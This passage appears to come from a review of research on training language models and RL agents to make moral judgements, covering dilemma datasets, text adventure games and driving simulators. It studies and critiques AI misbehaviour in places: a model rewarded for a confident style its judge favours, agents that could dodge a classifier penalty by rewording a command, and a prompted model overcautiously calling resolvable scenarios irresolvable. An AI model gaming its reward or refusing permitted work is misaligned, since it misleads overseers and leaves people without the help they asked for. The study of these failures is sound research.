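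The deontological model's scores don't fit the opposite shortcut, always choosing the first option. That would make virtue ethics its second-highest score, but its second-highest was utilitarian. Its 0.657 has a different weakness. An and Du tested the model throughout training and reported its best result, which favours a checkpoint that happens to suit those 50 test cases. The score peaked at step 75 and then declined, which they suggest may be due to overfitting or instability. Using a separate set of scenarios to choose the checkpoint would avoid the problem, but the split left only two spare. The utilitarian model is less exposed to it because its best score came at the final step.

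An and Du think virtue training failed because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. This can't be the whole explanation, because a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room to improve. With τ at 0.15, that score corresponds to a lead of only 16 points over the other frameworks. The difficulty of codifying virtue may matter more, since a fixed label and a keyword list leave out most of what a virtue ethicist would consider.

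The test shows transfer to new cases of the same kind. An and Du call it out-of-distribution, but their definition requires only that no scenario appears in both the training and test sets. The 50 test cases have the same source, format and labeller as the 119 training cases. A model that does well on them has done more than memorise answers, but it may have learned Claude's habits or a pattern in the options instead of a moral framework.

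### Rewarding the better argument

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model without labels by having it judge its own arguments. They used the 4B version of Gemma-4, an open model from Google, and their 156 solver-checked dilemmas from novels. Each prompt contains a dilemma and an instruction to resolve it through one of five frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. The model writes eight answers, then compares every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If its preference changes with the order, the comparison counts as a tie.

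A formula similar to Bradley-Terry, but with room for ties, turns the comparisons into a strength s for each answer:

P(answer i beats answer j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + ν exp(s_j)), with ν > 1

If ν is 1.5, two equally strong answers each win 40 per cent of the time and tie in the other 20 per cent. The researchers then subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that is long for its group. An answer's advantage is its score after any penalty minus the average score of the other seven. The researchers apply the update only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning the model writes first, and call this masked thinking.

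Training taught the model a confident writing style that its judge rewarded, rather than a particular moral theory. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Of the style features that changed consistently, words of obligation were most strongly linked to the reward. The new style appeared under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary declined in answers to Kantian prompts, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

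The length penalty also failed to keep answers short. It compares each answer only with the other seven in its group, so when all eight get longer together, none is penalised for the added length. The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words.

### Consistent and valid moral judgement

A moral judgement is consistent if it stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options. It is valid if it is right or, when nobody can establish what is right, if it doesn't rest on a bad premise or a wish to please. The Kantian crash agent was perfectly consistent because it always maintained course, but it would have been just as consistent if maintaining course were always wrong. Researchers often measure consistency because they can do so without knowing the right answer.

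De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested both on three benchmarks they had not used in training. They also tested the untrained model with four carefully chosen example answers in its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
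| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not reported |

On the 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options fell from about 97 to 45. The model also gave more direct answers to everyday requests for advice.

The model became more confident, but its judgement did not improve. The test for moral sycophancy (siding with whoever is asking) presents a conflict from each person's point of view. The model sided with both narrators almost as often after training as before, although they can't both be right. It also became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem. Scores from a larger judge model changed in the same direction but were far higher, at 54.3 per cent before training and 58.6 per cent after, so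 the percentages in that row of the table are unreliable. Accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell by 3.1 points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.8).

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can improve consistency without improving validity. The evidence supports this, but it is weaker on whether moral judgement became worse. Finding the moral of a fable is partly a reading exercise, so a model could get worse at it without giving worse advice. Moral sycophancy is also a kind of inconsistency, since the model's verdict changes with the narrator. Training reduced the effect of reordering the options on verdicts, but not the effect of changing the narrator. Researchers should therefore specify which changes should leave a verdict the same. In a crash, reordering the options should not change the verdict, but swapping the positions of the single person and the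 group of three should be able to change it.

Even the gain in consistency was limited to one task. When the trained model compared pairs written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

Putting four examples in the prompt takes far less compute than the training run, which took 24 hours on 32 chips. The prompt did better than training on order and sycophancy but much worse on framing. It also made the model overcautious: of 587 scenarios on which people agree, the model called 32 irresolvable, compared with 5 before training and 3 after. The results depend heavily on which examples are used. With four random ones, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4 per cent of cases, and sycophancy rose to 48.8 per cent. An and Du compare their trained models only with the model before GRPO, so a few examples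 in the prompt might have achieved some of the same gains.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training on synthetic dilemmas. Verdicts depended on order about as often as after training on the novels (1.0 point more, interval 0.9 fewer to 3.1 more), but sycophancy was 4.6 points higher. The dilemmas may have little to do with this increase, since sycophancy was also 3.7 points higher in another run that used the novels but also trained the preliminary reasoning. The researchers ran each version only once, so the differences could also come from chance variation between runs. Most of the new style appeared after synthetic training too. This suggests that, with this reward, the judge's preferences influenced the model more than the source of the dilemmas did, and that better dilemmas alone probably wouldn't have improved its judgement.

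The model had trained on long arguments for an assigned framework, and these benchmarks test whether that training transfers to different text tasks, namely giving verdicts, advising people and interpreting fables. The confident style carried over, but the model's moral judgement showed no sign of improving.

### Moral rewards without labelled dilemmas

Games with known payoffs avoid the need for labels or a judge, because a program can calculate a moral reward from the payoffs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used this approach with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The prompt describes the state of the game, and the language model answers with an action. The payoffs in each round are:

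| Model's action | Opponent's action | Model's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The selfish reward is the model's own payoff, which is always higher if it defects. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. With these rewards, Tennant and colleagues need no dataset of moral preferences, and anyone can read the rule the model is learning.

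The rules have predictable weaknesses. Cooperating adds 2 to the players' combined payoff whatever the opponent does, so a utilitarian model should keep cooperating with an opponent who always defects. It would earn 0 in every round while the opponent earned 4. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could leave them open to exploitation. The deontological rule allows retaliation only because it doesn't penalize anything the model does after the opponent defects.

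The prisoner's dilemma is also not a moral dilemma in the sense used for crashes, because cooperating wrongs nobody. Training on it teaches a model to give up its own gain for someone else's benefit. A car that must hit either one bystander or two people ahead has nothing of its own to give up, so training on the game doesn't prepare a model for that choice.

Tennant and colleagues report that some of the moral strategies carried over to other matrix games, which also present two players with a small table of payoffs. An and Du object that this doesn't establish that the model had generalised, because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. The first objection is fair, since a new payoff table is more like another item of the same kind than a different task, but it applies equally to An and Du's own 50 test scenarios.

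### From payoff games to questions about crashes

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested models much further from their training material in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, so the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, learned to imitate worked solutions. The solutions were for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The researchers wrote a program to solve the game for two characters and trained a copy of GPT-4o on 400 solutions for each.

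The rational character maximises its own expected payoff. The moral character gives equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff it would receive if its opponent followed the same strategy. Lu and colleagues call the second payoff Kantian because it is based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This is a loose reading of Kant, since it counts only the character's own points.

One of their examples shows how the two characters come apart. Mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. The program assumes that the opponent cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent in reply to cooperation and 11 per cent in reply to defection. Averaged over both roles, the two best strategies compare as follows:

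| Strategy | Payoff against the expected opponent | Payoff if the opponent does the same | Equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, always defect in reply | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, repay cooperation, defect after a defection | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

The rational character chooses the action with the higher number in the first column of payoffs, so it defects in reply. The moral character chooses the action with the higher average, so it repays cooperation. Nobody had to label anything, but the researchers had to choose the weight of one half.

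After training, the rational model never repaid cooperation, while the moral model did so 89 per cent of the time. The rational model also learned to cooperate whenever it moved first, which the researchers hadn't intended. In one game, its own stated beliefs implied an expected payoff of about 50 for defecting and 27.5 for cooperating, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of examples caused this. To separate the characters clearly, they had filled 80 per cent of the dataset with games in which the target character's best strategy was unlike that of other types, and in many of those games cooperating first led to a higher payoff. The model appears to have learned to cooperate first instead of learning to compare the payoffs. Anyone who filters synthetic dilemmas for clear contrasts could run into the same problem.

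The researchers then asked the models about self-driving cars. The questions come from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, although the researchers call this the Moral Machine experiment. In the first set, a car can swerve and kill its one passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. GPT-4o often refused to answer, so they added an instruction explaining that the case was hypothetical.

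The rational model, the moral model and the untrained GPT-4o judged swerving to be right in all 200 of their sessions, whereas 74 to 79 per cent of people did. Because the untrained model already gave this answer every time, the question can't show whether anything transferred from the games.

The models did differ in their predictions of how manufacturers would program such a car. When the passenger was someone else, untrained GPT-4o predicted in 49 per cent of sessions that the car would stay on course. The moral model predicted this in 4 per cent of sessions and the rational model in none.

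They also differed when Lu and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to buy each type of car. In this version, 20 pedestrians are at risk and the buyer travels with a family member or a co-worker.

| Type of car and companion | Untrained GPT-4o | Rational model | Moral model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, with family | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 | About 27 |
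| Saves the most lives, with co-worker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | About 37 |
| Protects passengers, with family | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| Protects passengers, with co-worker | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.3 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the moral model's nearly identical answers for family and co-workers as Kantian impartiality. But with family in the car, its score for the life-saving car was almost the same as the untrained model's, so the moral training changed little there. The rational model changed far more, which Lu and colleagues attribute to self-interest. A self-interested model should be willing to buy the protective car for its family, yet this model's willingness to buy one was zero. Its average of 20 for the life-saving car also combines very different answers. The standard deviation was 40, as it would be if the model had answered 100 in 40 sessions and 0 in the other 160.

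Training on the games changed the models' answers on a different text task, but neither character's theory explains the new answers well. The models' predictions about how cars would be programmed changed, as did their answers about what they would buy, but their verdicts on whether swerving was right stayed unanimous.

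## Training agents in text adventure games

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description of a scene, gives a command and reads what happens next, often for hundreds of turns. An early burglary can therefore affect everything that follows, whereas a written dilemma ends once the model answers it. Training on labelled dilemmas rewards the answer labelled as right, but a game awards points for progress, however the player achieves it, so an agent can score lower by doing the right thing.

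### One decision in Zork

In *Zork I*, a 1980s game from Infocom, the player can break into a house and take things from the kitchen. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this burglary to show how a game can award points for an action labelled as morally harmful.

A reinforcement learning agent plays a text adventure game one command at a time. At each step, the game prints a description of the scene. *Zork I* allows about 10¹⁴ commands at each step, far too many to compare, so a small language model generates a few plausible ones, such as "enter house" and "go north". A second network estimates each command's Q-value, the total future reward expected after giving it. The agent picks a command, favouring high Q-values, and the game returns a new description and any points. A game with moral labels also returns a harm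 score, which researchers can use for training or keep for testing.

### Labelling the source code

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, added moral labels to 25 Infocom games, which together contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Graduate and undergraduate students learned the games' programming language, read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked the lines that produce morally relevant events. The work took six months and required technical skill that ordinary crowdworkers lacked. Because the students worked from the source code, the labels cover events that players may never have triggered.

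Each label has three parts: whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person is labelled bad for others with degree 3, theft with degree 2, and trespassing or lying with degree 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, but never below 1. The team marked an act as bad if it was bad in some respect, even if other considerations could outweigh that. Breaking into a house therefore gets the same label whether the player wants to steal silver or is looking for a kidnapped child.

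Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios gave the same full label 95 per cent of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found much less agreement when they gave crowdworkers the same definitions and showed them 210 labelled events, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the original labels on whether an event was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but on the full label only 24 per cent. They also often disagreed with one another about good or bad, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the mismatch may come from careless answers, but context can also change a verdict, and labels attached to lines of code leave out most of the context.

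The labels also show that the games' own points sometimes reward immoral actions. Hendrycks and colleagues checked expert walkthroughs that earn the maximum score with few unnecessary immoral actions, and found that 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were still immoral. An agent trained only on points would learn to kill a lizard gruesomely in one scene, because that earns points, and to ignore an old man in another, because helping him earns nothing.

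### Penalising commands that look wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels for testing only, because nobody could supply a human judgement for every action an agent takes in training. For the training signal, they used a classifier, a language model that had learned from short everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong. It takes a sentence such as "I enter house." and returns a score f for how immoral the action seems. If the score is above 0.39, the agent's estimate for that command drops by 10:

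Q′(scene, command) = Q(scene, command) − 10 × [1 if f(command) > 0.39, otherwise 0]

The agent turns these values into probabilities, with each command's share proportional to exp(Q′). With invented numbers for the scene outside the house, the calculation looks like this:

| Command | Q | f | Q′ | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter house | 6.0 | 0.62 | −4.0 | 88% | 0.03% |
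| Go north | 3.5 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 7% | 62% |
| Read leaflet | 3.0 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 4% | 38% |

The penalty is large enough to work as a ban, but a command that scores 0.38 incurs no penalty. The classifier also takes only the command as input, so "take knife" gets the same score in the player's own kitchen as in a stranger's.

The researchers ran each agent from five starting points in every game and added up the degrees of all the wrongs it did to others in an episode:

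| Player | Harm to others | Percentage of remaining points earned | Harm per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| Agent trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Same agent with classifier penalty | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Same agent with penalty from the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The classifier penalty reduced harm by 39 per cent and left progress almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues write that harm fell by 64 per cent and that it fell in 23 of the 25 games, but their tables show 39 per cent and 22 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the total reduction. Across the other 23 games, harm fell by about 26 per cent.

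The penalty may look as if it barely lowers scores only because none of these agents got far. They earned less than 4 per cent of the available points, while the experts who earned all of them did far more harm. The experts finished the detective game *Deadline* without doing any wrong to others but accumulated 37.6 points of harm in *Zork II*. An agent that refused to do anything wrong could therefore complete *Deadline* but might well get stuck in *Zork II*.

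When the researchers replaced the classifier with the true labels, harm fell almost to zero, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. Given one harmful and one harmless command from the games, the classifier rated the harmful one as worse only 72.5 per cent of the time. The researchers set the threshold so that 10 per cent of harmless commands would exceed it. This required the game labels, so it departed slightly from their rule of using the labels only for testing.

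They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action, instead of lowering the Q-value beforehand. This was less effective, with a harm score of 2.15 using the classifier and 1.26 using the true labels. The agent has to act immorally before it can learn from the lower reward, whereas a lower Q-value discourages the action from the start. But a later penalty can reflect what the action caused, which matters when a harmless-looking command hurts someone.

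### Changing which commands the agent considers

Ammanabrolu and colleagues apply moral judgement earlier, in the small language model that proposes commands. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a large model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday behaviour. Before the agent plays, Delphi rates the actions in transcripts of other games as good, neutral or bad. The small model then learns to propose commands from these transcripts, and each example's training loss is multiplied by one minus the probability that the action is bad.

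Suppose Delphi gives "take silverware" a 0.9 probability of being bad and "open window" a 0.1 probability. Training then weights the theft by 0.1 and opening the window by 0.9, so the small model learns to propose far fewer thefts. Delphi rates each action together with the surrounding descriptions, which Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier does not take as input. The small model is about a hundredth the size of Delphi, which makes it practical to run at every step.

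GALAD's average harm was 1.26, 15 per cent lower than the classifier penalty's 1.48. The scale ignores how severe the harm was because the crowdworkers had agreed so little about severity. GALAD also completed slightly more of the games, 3.76 per cent against 3.39. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25 per cent reduction, but that is in harm per unit of progress.

To test whether bad behaviour helps an agent progress, they reversed the weighting and trained a version that prefers unacceptable actions. It did more harm (2.20) and made slightly less progress (3.49 per cent). They conclude that morality and success don't always conflict, since a player sometimes needs to help someone to advance. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because progress differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point and all the agents got stuck early.

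Filtering the candidate actions can remove ones needed to help someone, and a harm score doesn't measure this. If breaking a window is the only way to rescue someone, a proposal model that has learned to avoid vandalism may never propose it.

### Choosing from a menu

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has players choose actions from a list rather than type commands as they do in Infocom games. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. Its labels cover 13 kinds of violation, including deception, killing and stealing, as well as the power the player gains and any loss of well-being for other characters.

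*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene in which a hunter called Renfrew holds the player at gunpoint until an ally distracts him. The player can then shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Because eliminating him is one of the game's achievements, training an agent on achievements encourages it to shoot. Swoboda and Lauwaert call shooting him immoral, though many people would accept it as self-defence.

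Swoboda and Lauwaert used Pan and colleagues' results, without running new agents, to argue against the view that technology is always morally neutral. An agent with a classifier penalty behaved better than the same agent without it in ten categories of violation, but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the classifier's training examples may not have clearly marked white lies as wrong, or that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the data. GPT-4 told to behave morally did better than plain GPT-4 in every category except deception. The best-behaved agent was also told to ignore achievements, some of which require wrongdoing, such as being very mean to a child.

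A fall in violations doesn't by itself show that an agent has a moral value built in, because an agent that plays badly may also do less harm. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, provide the comparison needed to check this. They trained an agent on points in each of ten MACHIAVELLI games, then adjusted its choices during play without retraining it. The adjusted probability of an action is

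π(action) = (1 − α) × P_game(action) + α × P_moral(action)

P_game comes from the trained agent and P_moral from a classifier for one kind of violation, such as killing. Suppose the agent gives shooting, grabbing and kicking probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the Renfrew scene, while the killing classifier gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. With α at 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.375, 0.325 and 0.30, so shooting is still the most likely choice. With α at 0.8, they are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.42, so the agent will probably spare him.

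| Agent | Percentage of available points | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a classifier penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B with a moral prompt | 12.4 | 97 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 |

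The random agent committed far fewer violations than the agent trained on points, although it has no moral model. The two Llama agents and the fully adjusted agent were close to the random agent in both points and violations, so their low violation counts are poor evidence of moral values. The agent trained with a penalty better supports Swoboda and Lauwaert's case. It kept 93 per cent of the unpenalised agent's points while avoiding about nine-tenths of the violations that agent committed beyond the random agent's count.

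Mujtaba and colleagues consider their method better because it leads to fewer violations. Yet with α at 0.5, the agent loses nearly half its points and commits only about six fewer violations, on the same scale, than the agent trained with a penalty. Training with a penalty seems better unless retraining is too expensive or people want to change the moral priorities later. Applying the adjustment in reverse to the penalised agent raised deception, killing and intended harm almost to the level of the agent trained on points alone. Tennant and colleagues mention the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that ethical reasoning is harder to remove if an agent learns it together with its other abilities. Here, however, a penalty applied throughout training gave little protection against someone who could change the final probabilities.

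The overall figures for the adjusted agents are averages across agents that each targeted one kind of violation. At α = 1, the agent that targeted killing killed about half as often as the random agent. But agents that killed and physically harmed less tended to lie and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because many scenes offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. A choice between killing a guard and lying to him is closer to a moral dilemma than most events in these games, but either option adds one to a simple count of violations.

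Their classifiers also produce many false alarms. On average, they detected 90 per cent of violations and classified 89 per cent of actions correctly. The data contain only about 100 examples of killing and nearly 20,000 other actions. If the killing classifier performed at those average rates, it would catch about 90 of the killings and wrongly flag about 2,200 other actions. These errors matter less when the method only compares the options within a scene, but they would make the classifier a poor basis for banning actions outright. Mujtaba and colleagues also discarded training examples on which crowdworkers had disagreed, so the classifiers had few contested cases to learn from.

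### Newer language models on the Infocom games

The agents of 2021 and 2022 got stuck so early that researchers could learn little about how an agent behaves when it plays well. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models released up to August 2025 on 25 Infocom games, without training them on the games. On each of up to 500 turns, the model received the full history of play and gave brief reasoning and one command. In a second run, the prompt also included the official hint booklets.

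Phan and colleagues measured progress by the share of essential milestones reached, and harm by adding up the Jiminy Cricket degrees:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
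| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The harm scores can't be compared directly with those from 2021, because episodes then lasted at most 100 actions. In the table, Llama 4 Scout did the least harm but also made hardly any progress. Grok 4 and o3 progressed about equally far, but Grok 4 did over 60 per cent more harm without hints, so the games can't have required all the harm it did.

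Longer runs support the same conclusion. When Phan and colleagues extended the runs without hints from 500 to 800 turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose by only 2.2 percentage points, while its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Its rate of harm was about two and a half times as high in the last 300 turns as in the first 500. GPT-5's rate hardly changed, but it also made little progress in the extra turns. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their much weaker agents, which earned most of their points early in an episode but went on doing harm at a nearly constant rate. Stopping an agent that no longer makes progress would therefore prevent some harm with little loss of progress.

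The scores describe how the models behaved when they were told only to finish the game and given no moral guidance. A model might have avoided much of this harm if the prompt had included an instruction to do so. Phan and colleagues also let the models return to any earlier point in the game, which made it easier to experiment with harm. A model could attack a character, see what happened and go back. The harm score adds up every harmful act, so it presumably includes acts that the model later undid.

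Neither 2025 study fills the gap left by the early experiments. Phan and colleagues tested capable models but gave them no moral instruction or penalty in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues tested moral steering on small agents trained for a single game, and gave moral prompts only to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. A useful next experiment would take a model that can finish some of the games, run it with and without a moral penalty, and compare how many games it finishes in each case.

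### Temptations instead of dilemmas

Most labelled events in these games are ordinary wrongs that the player can avoid. The penalised agent in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments had an average harm score of 1.90, of which only 0.054 came from the worst category, which includes killing and torture. The rest came from acts such as theft, trespassing and rudeness. The agent may earn fewer points by avoiding these acts, but avoiding them rarely harms anyone. The games therefore test whether an agent resists temptation, as the prisoner's dilemma did for language models, but give it much less practice in choosing between two harms.

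The penalty method also cannot help when every option is wrong. Suppose a car in the invented crash expects future rewards of 4 for maintaining course, 2 for swerving left and 1 for swerving right. All three actions hit someone, so a good classifier flags them all and the penalty lowers their values to −6, −8 and −9. The order doesn't change, so the car still maintains course, as its ordinary reward favoured. Blending probabilities has the same weakness if the classifier rates all three actions as equally bad, because it then adds the same amount to each. A classifier that made finer judgements could separate the options, but it would need training on labelled dilemmas, which are scarce and which the games were supposed to replace.

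An agent can exploit a classifier's mistakes without intending to deceive it. Infocom games often accept several wordings for the same act. If "steal lamp" scores 0.6 and "take lamp" scores 0.2, the penalty may remove only the first command, and the agent can still earn the points for having the lamp by using the second. Training on points will then favour "take lamp". Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but a classifier that judges commands without their context would be especially vulnerable to this.

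Finally, a game's writer decides what each action leads to. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that in MACHIAVELLI, the same choice in the same scene always produces the same next scene with the same labels. The player may not know whether the shot at Renfrew will hit, but the writer has already decided. An agent that plays the scene many times learns the fixed outcome and gets no practice in weighing a small chance of death against a large chance of injury. If the writer likes to reward daring, the agent also learns that risks tend to turn out well.

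Students could annotate every event in an Infocom game because its source code lists them all, but there is no such list for real roads. Ammanabrolu and colleagues consider agents trained on text suited to settings where changes to the world are made through language, and say that work building on theirs is not directly relevant to robotics. Their agent learned to avoid the silverware, but it never had to judge distance or speed, as a driving agent must.

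## Giving moral rewards in simulated traffic

A driving simulator gives an agent the distances and speeds that a text game lacks, and the agent can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. The simulator records collisions, but researchers still have to decide how bad each one is and build that judgement into the reward. They have based these rewards on ordinary human behaviour, moral theories, language model evaluations and estimates of injury. Their simulations range from a trolley on a grid to recorded traffic from American cities.

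### Rewarding what most people do

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) wanted designers to reward an agent only for its task and use data on human behaviour to teach it ethics. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. They inferred that an action people almost never take in a given situation is probably wrong, and one they almost always take is probably right.

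Their method, ethics shaping, compares the agent's probability of taking each action with a person's. The agent receives a penalty for taking an action that people almost never take if it is more likely to do so than they are, and a bonus for taking an action that people usually take if it is less likely to do so than they are. Both are proportional to the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so they shrink as the agent behaves more like people.

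In one of their tasks, the agent drives along a five-lane road where injured cats sometimes lie. The ordinary reward is 0.5 for driving straight and −20 for hitting another car, with nothing for the cats. Suppose a cat lies ahead and the neighbouring lanes are free. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | People | Agent | Ordinary reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
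| Drive straight | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.5 | −2.13 |
| Move left | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With a scaling factor of 1, the divergence of 2.63 becomes the penalty for driving straight. Moving left or right earns no bonus, because people divide evenly between the two and neither counts as the usual action, but the penalty alone is enough to make the agent change lanes.

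The shaped agent hit clearly fewer cats than an unshaped one and collided with other cars about as often. A second task replaced the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in the traffic. The agent rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. The shaped agent rescued more people than the unshaped one but earned slightly less ordinary reward. Because the same manoeuvre counts as harm in one task and rescue in the other, the agent learns nothing about what hitting or helping someone involves.

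Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour from rules, with some random variation, rather than recording people. In the cat task, the rule was to avoid cats first and other cars second, an order many drivers would reverse. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a rule from behaviour, but not that ordinary driving follows the right rules. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, ethics shaping would teach a car to do the same.

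The method also helps little in a contested dilemma. If 60 per cent of people would swerve and 40 per cent would stay on course, neither action is rare or common enough to trigger a correction. Wu and Lin accept this restriction because they designed the method for norms that nearly everyone follows.

### Letting moral theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) let several moral theories influence the same agent to handle cases where the theories conflict. Each theory scores every action. The designer gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the agent has to combine the scores.

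Multiplying each score by its theory's credence and adding the results makes the decision depend on the units of the scores. In the invented crash, with two people ahead, one on the left and three on the right, the utilitarian scores for maintaining course, swerving left and swerving right were −2, −1 and −3. The Kantian scores were 0, −100 and −100. The car therefore swerves left only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 99 per cent. If Mbrice and colleagues had set the Kantian penalty at −1 instead of −100, the car would swerve left at any credence above 50 per cent.

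Variance voting removes the units. It subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the standard deviation before applying the credences. For the invented crash, this gives:

| Action | Utilitarian score, rescaled | Kantian score, rescaled | Total with credences of 50% each | Total with 70% utilitarian, 30% Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain course | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Swerve left | 1.22 | −0.71 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
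| Swerve right | −1.22 | −0.71 | −0.97 | −1.07 |

The car now swerves left when the credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 63 per cent. This calculation treats the crash as the only decision the agent makes. In the full method, the standard deviation reflects all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when the stakes are higher than usual by that theory's standards.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the idea in grid versions of the trolley problem, in which the agent can step onto a switch to divert the trolley. In one version, it can also push a large man onto the track. The utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing the man, −2 for diverting the trolley into two people and −X for letting it hit the X people ahead. The deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. Pushing scores best under utilitarianism and doing nothing scores best under deontology, but diverting the trolley is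 only one point below the best option under each. With five people ahead, a calculation like the one above gives diverting the highest score at any utilitarian credence between 25 and 75 per cent. In the experiment, the agent also chose the switch when the credences were fairly close.

They compared this with Nash voting, which gives each theory a budget of votes to spend during an episode. When an episode has only one decision, each theory puts all its votes on the action it ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins and the compromise is almost never chosen. When an episode contained two trolley problems, the theories learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first.

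Variance voting has a different flaw: adding an option that neither theory recommends can change the result. If the car in the invented crash can't swerve right, there are only two options to score, and the car swerves left at any utilitarian credence above 50 per cent. But at a credence of 60 per cent, adding such an option, a swerve right into three people, makes the car maintain course. Ecoffet and Lehman produced the same effect by adding a "doomsday" button that neither theory would recommend pressing. A theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every deterministic voting rule must be open to this kind of interference, override a unanimous preference or let one theory determine the outcome. A car's choice could therefore depend on how many manoeuvres its planner lists.

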